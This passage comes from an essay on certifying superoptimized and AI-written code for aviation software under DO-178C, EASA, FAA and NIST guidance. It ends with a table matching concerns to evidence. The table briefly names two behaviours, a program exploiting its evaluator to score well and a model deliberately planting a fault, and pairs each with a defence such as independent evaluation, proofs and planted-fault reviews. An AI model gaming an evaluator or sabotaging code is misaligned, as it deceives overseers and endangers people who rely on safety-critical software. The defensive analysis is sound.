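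Traceability is weaker than a full explanation. It shows what a piece of code is for, so a developer could trace Massalin's four instructions to the requirement to return a number's sign without being able to explain why they work. But under the standard, reviewers must also confirm that source code is accurate and meets its detailed requirements, which is difficult if they can't follow it. For the most critical software, developers must do extra checking if a compiler adds machine code that they can't trace to the source. Superoptimized code could easily cause the same problem. A supplement to the standard lets developers use formal proofs in place of some tests, so an equivalence check could provide part of the evidence.

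The rules also cover the tools that developers use. If nobody checks a code generator's output, the developers must show that the generator is reliable, with stronger evidence for more important software. They don't have to show this if they check the output as thoroughly as hand-written code. For a language model, checking the output looks much easier than showing that the model is reliable, because its output can vary from one request to the next.

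Regulators have left room for other methods. In June 2019, EASA and FAA officials and industry representatives formed a task force to decide how to judge alternatives to DO-178C. Two years later it published twenty criteria, each stating one purpose an alternative must serve. A developer who relied heavily on machine-checked proofs could in principle use these criteria to argue that the proofs serve the same purposes as the usual activities.

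Much of the recent guidance on AI concerns trained models that run inside a product, rather than ordinary code that a model wrote. EASA's first detailed regulatory proposal on AI, opened for consultation in November 2025, also concerns trained models. These models fit the older standards badly because those standards assume that engineers can trace and predict what software does. European regulators are writing general guidance before they approve the first applications, while the FAA is learning from individual applications.

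AI-written code without a trained model in it doesn't need a new category in the same way. DO-178C's objectives are the same whoever writes the code. NIST's 2024 guidance on developing AI software securely also doesn't separate human-written from AI-generated code, because NIST assumes that someone should evaluate all code before use. This approach is sensible for accidental faults but may not be strict enough for deliberate ones, since reviewers used to honest mistakes may not look for anything else.

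### Matching the evidence to the worry

An explanation, a proof and a long record of safe use can each answer some worries and not others.

| Worry | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| The program gives a wrong answer for some input | a test of every input, an equivalence check or a machine-checked proof |
| The specification leaves out something important | review by the people affected, trials with right and wrong answers, and an explanation of what the program takes into account |
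| The program got its score by exploiting the evaluator | a check by a separate evaluator that the search never used |
| The output depends on one chip or one set of conditions | tests across the operating envelope, and a physical explanation of any unusual effect |
| The system may suddenly fail after working for a long time | an analysis that rules out a slow build-up to failure, or a verified monitor with a safe fallback |
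| A model may have placed a fault deliberately | a proof against an independently written specification, limits on what the program can do, and reviews tested with planted faults |
| Engineers won't be able to repair or adapt the program | trials in which they predict the effect of a change and then make it |
| Scientists will learn nothing from the result | an explanation that lets them predict new cases without the full calculation |
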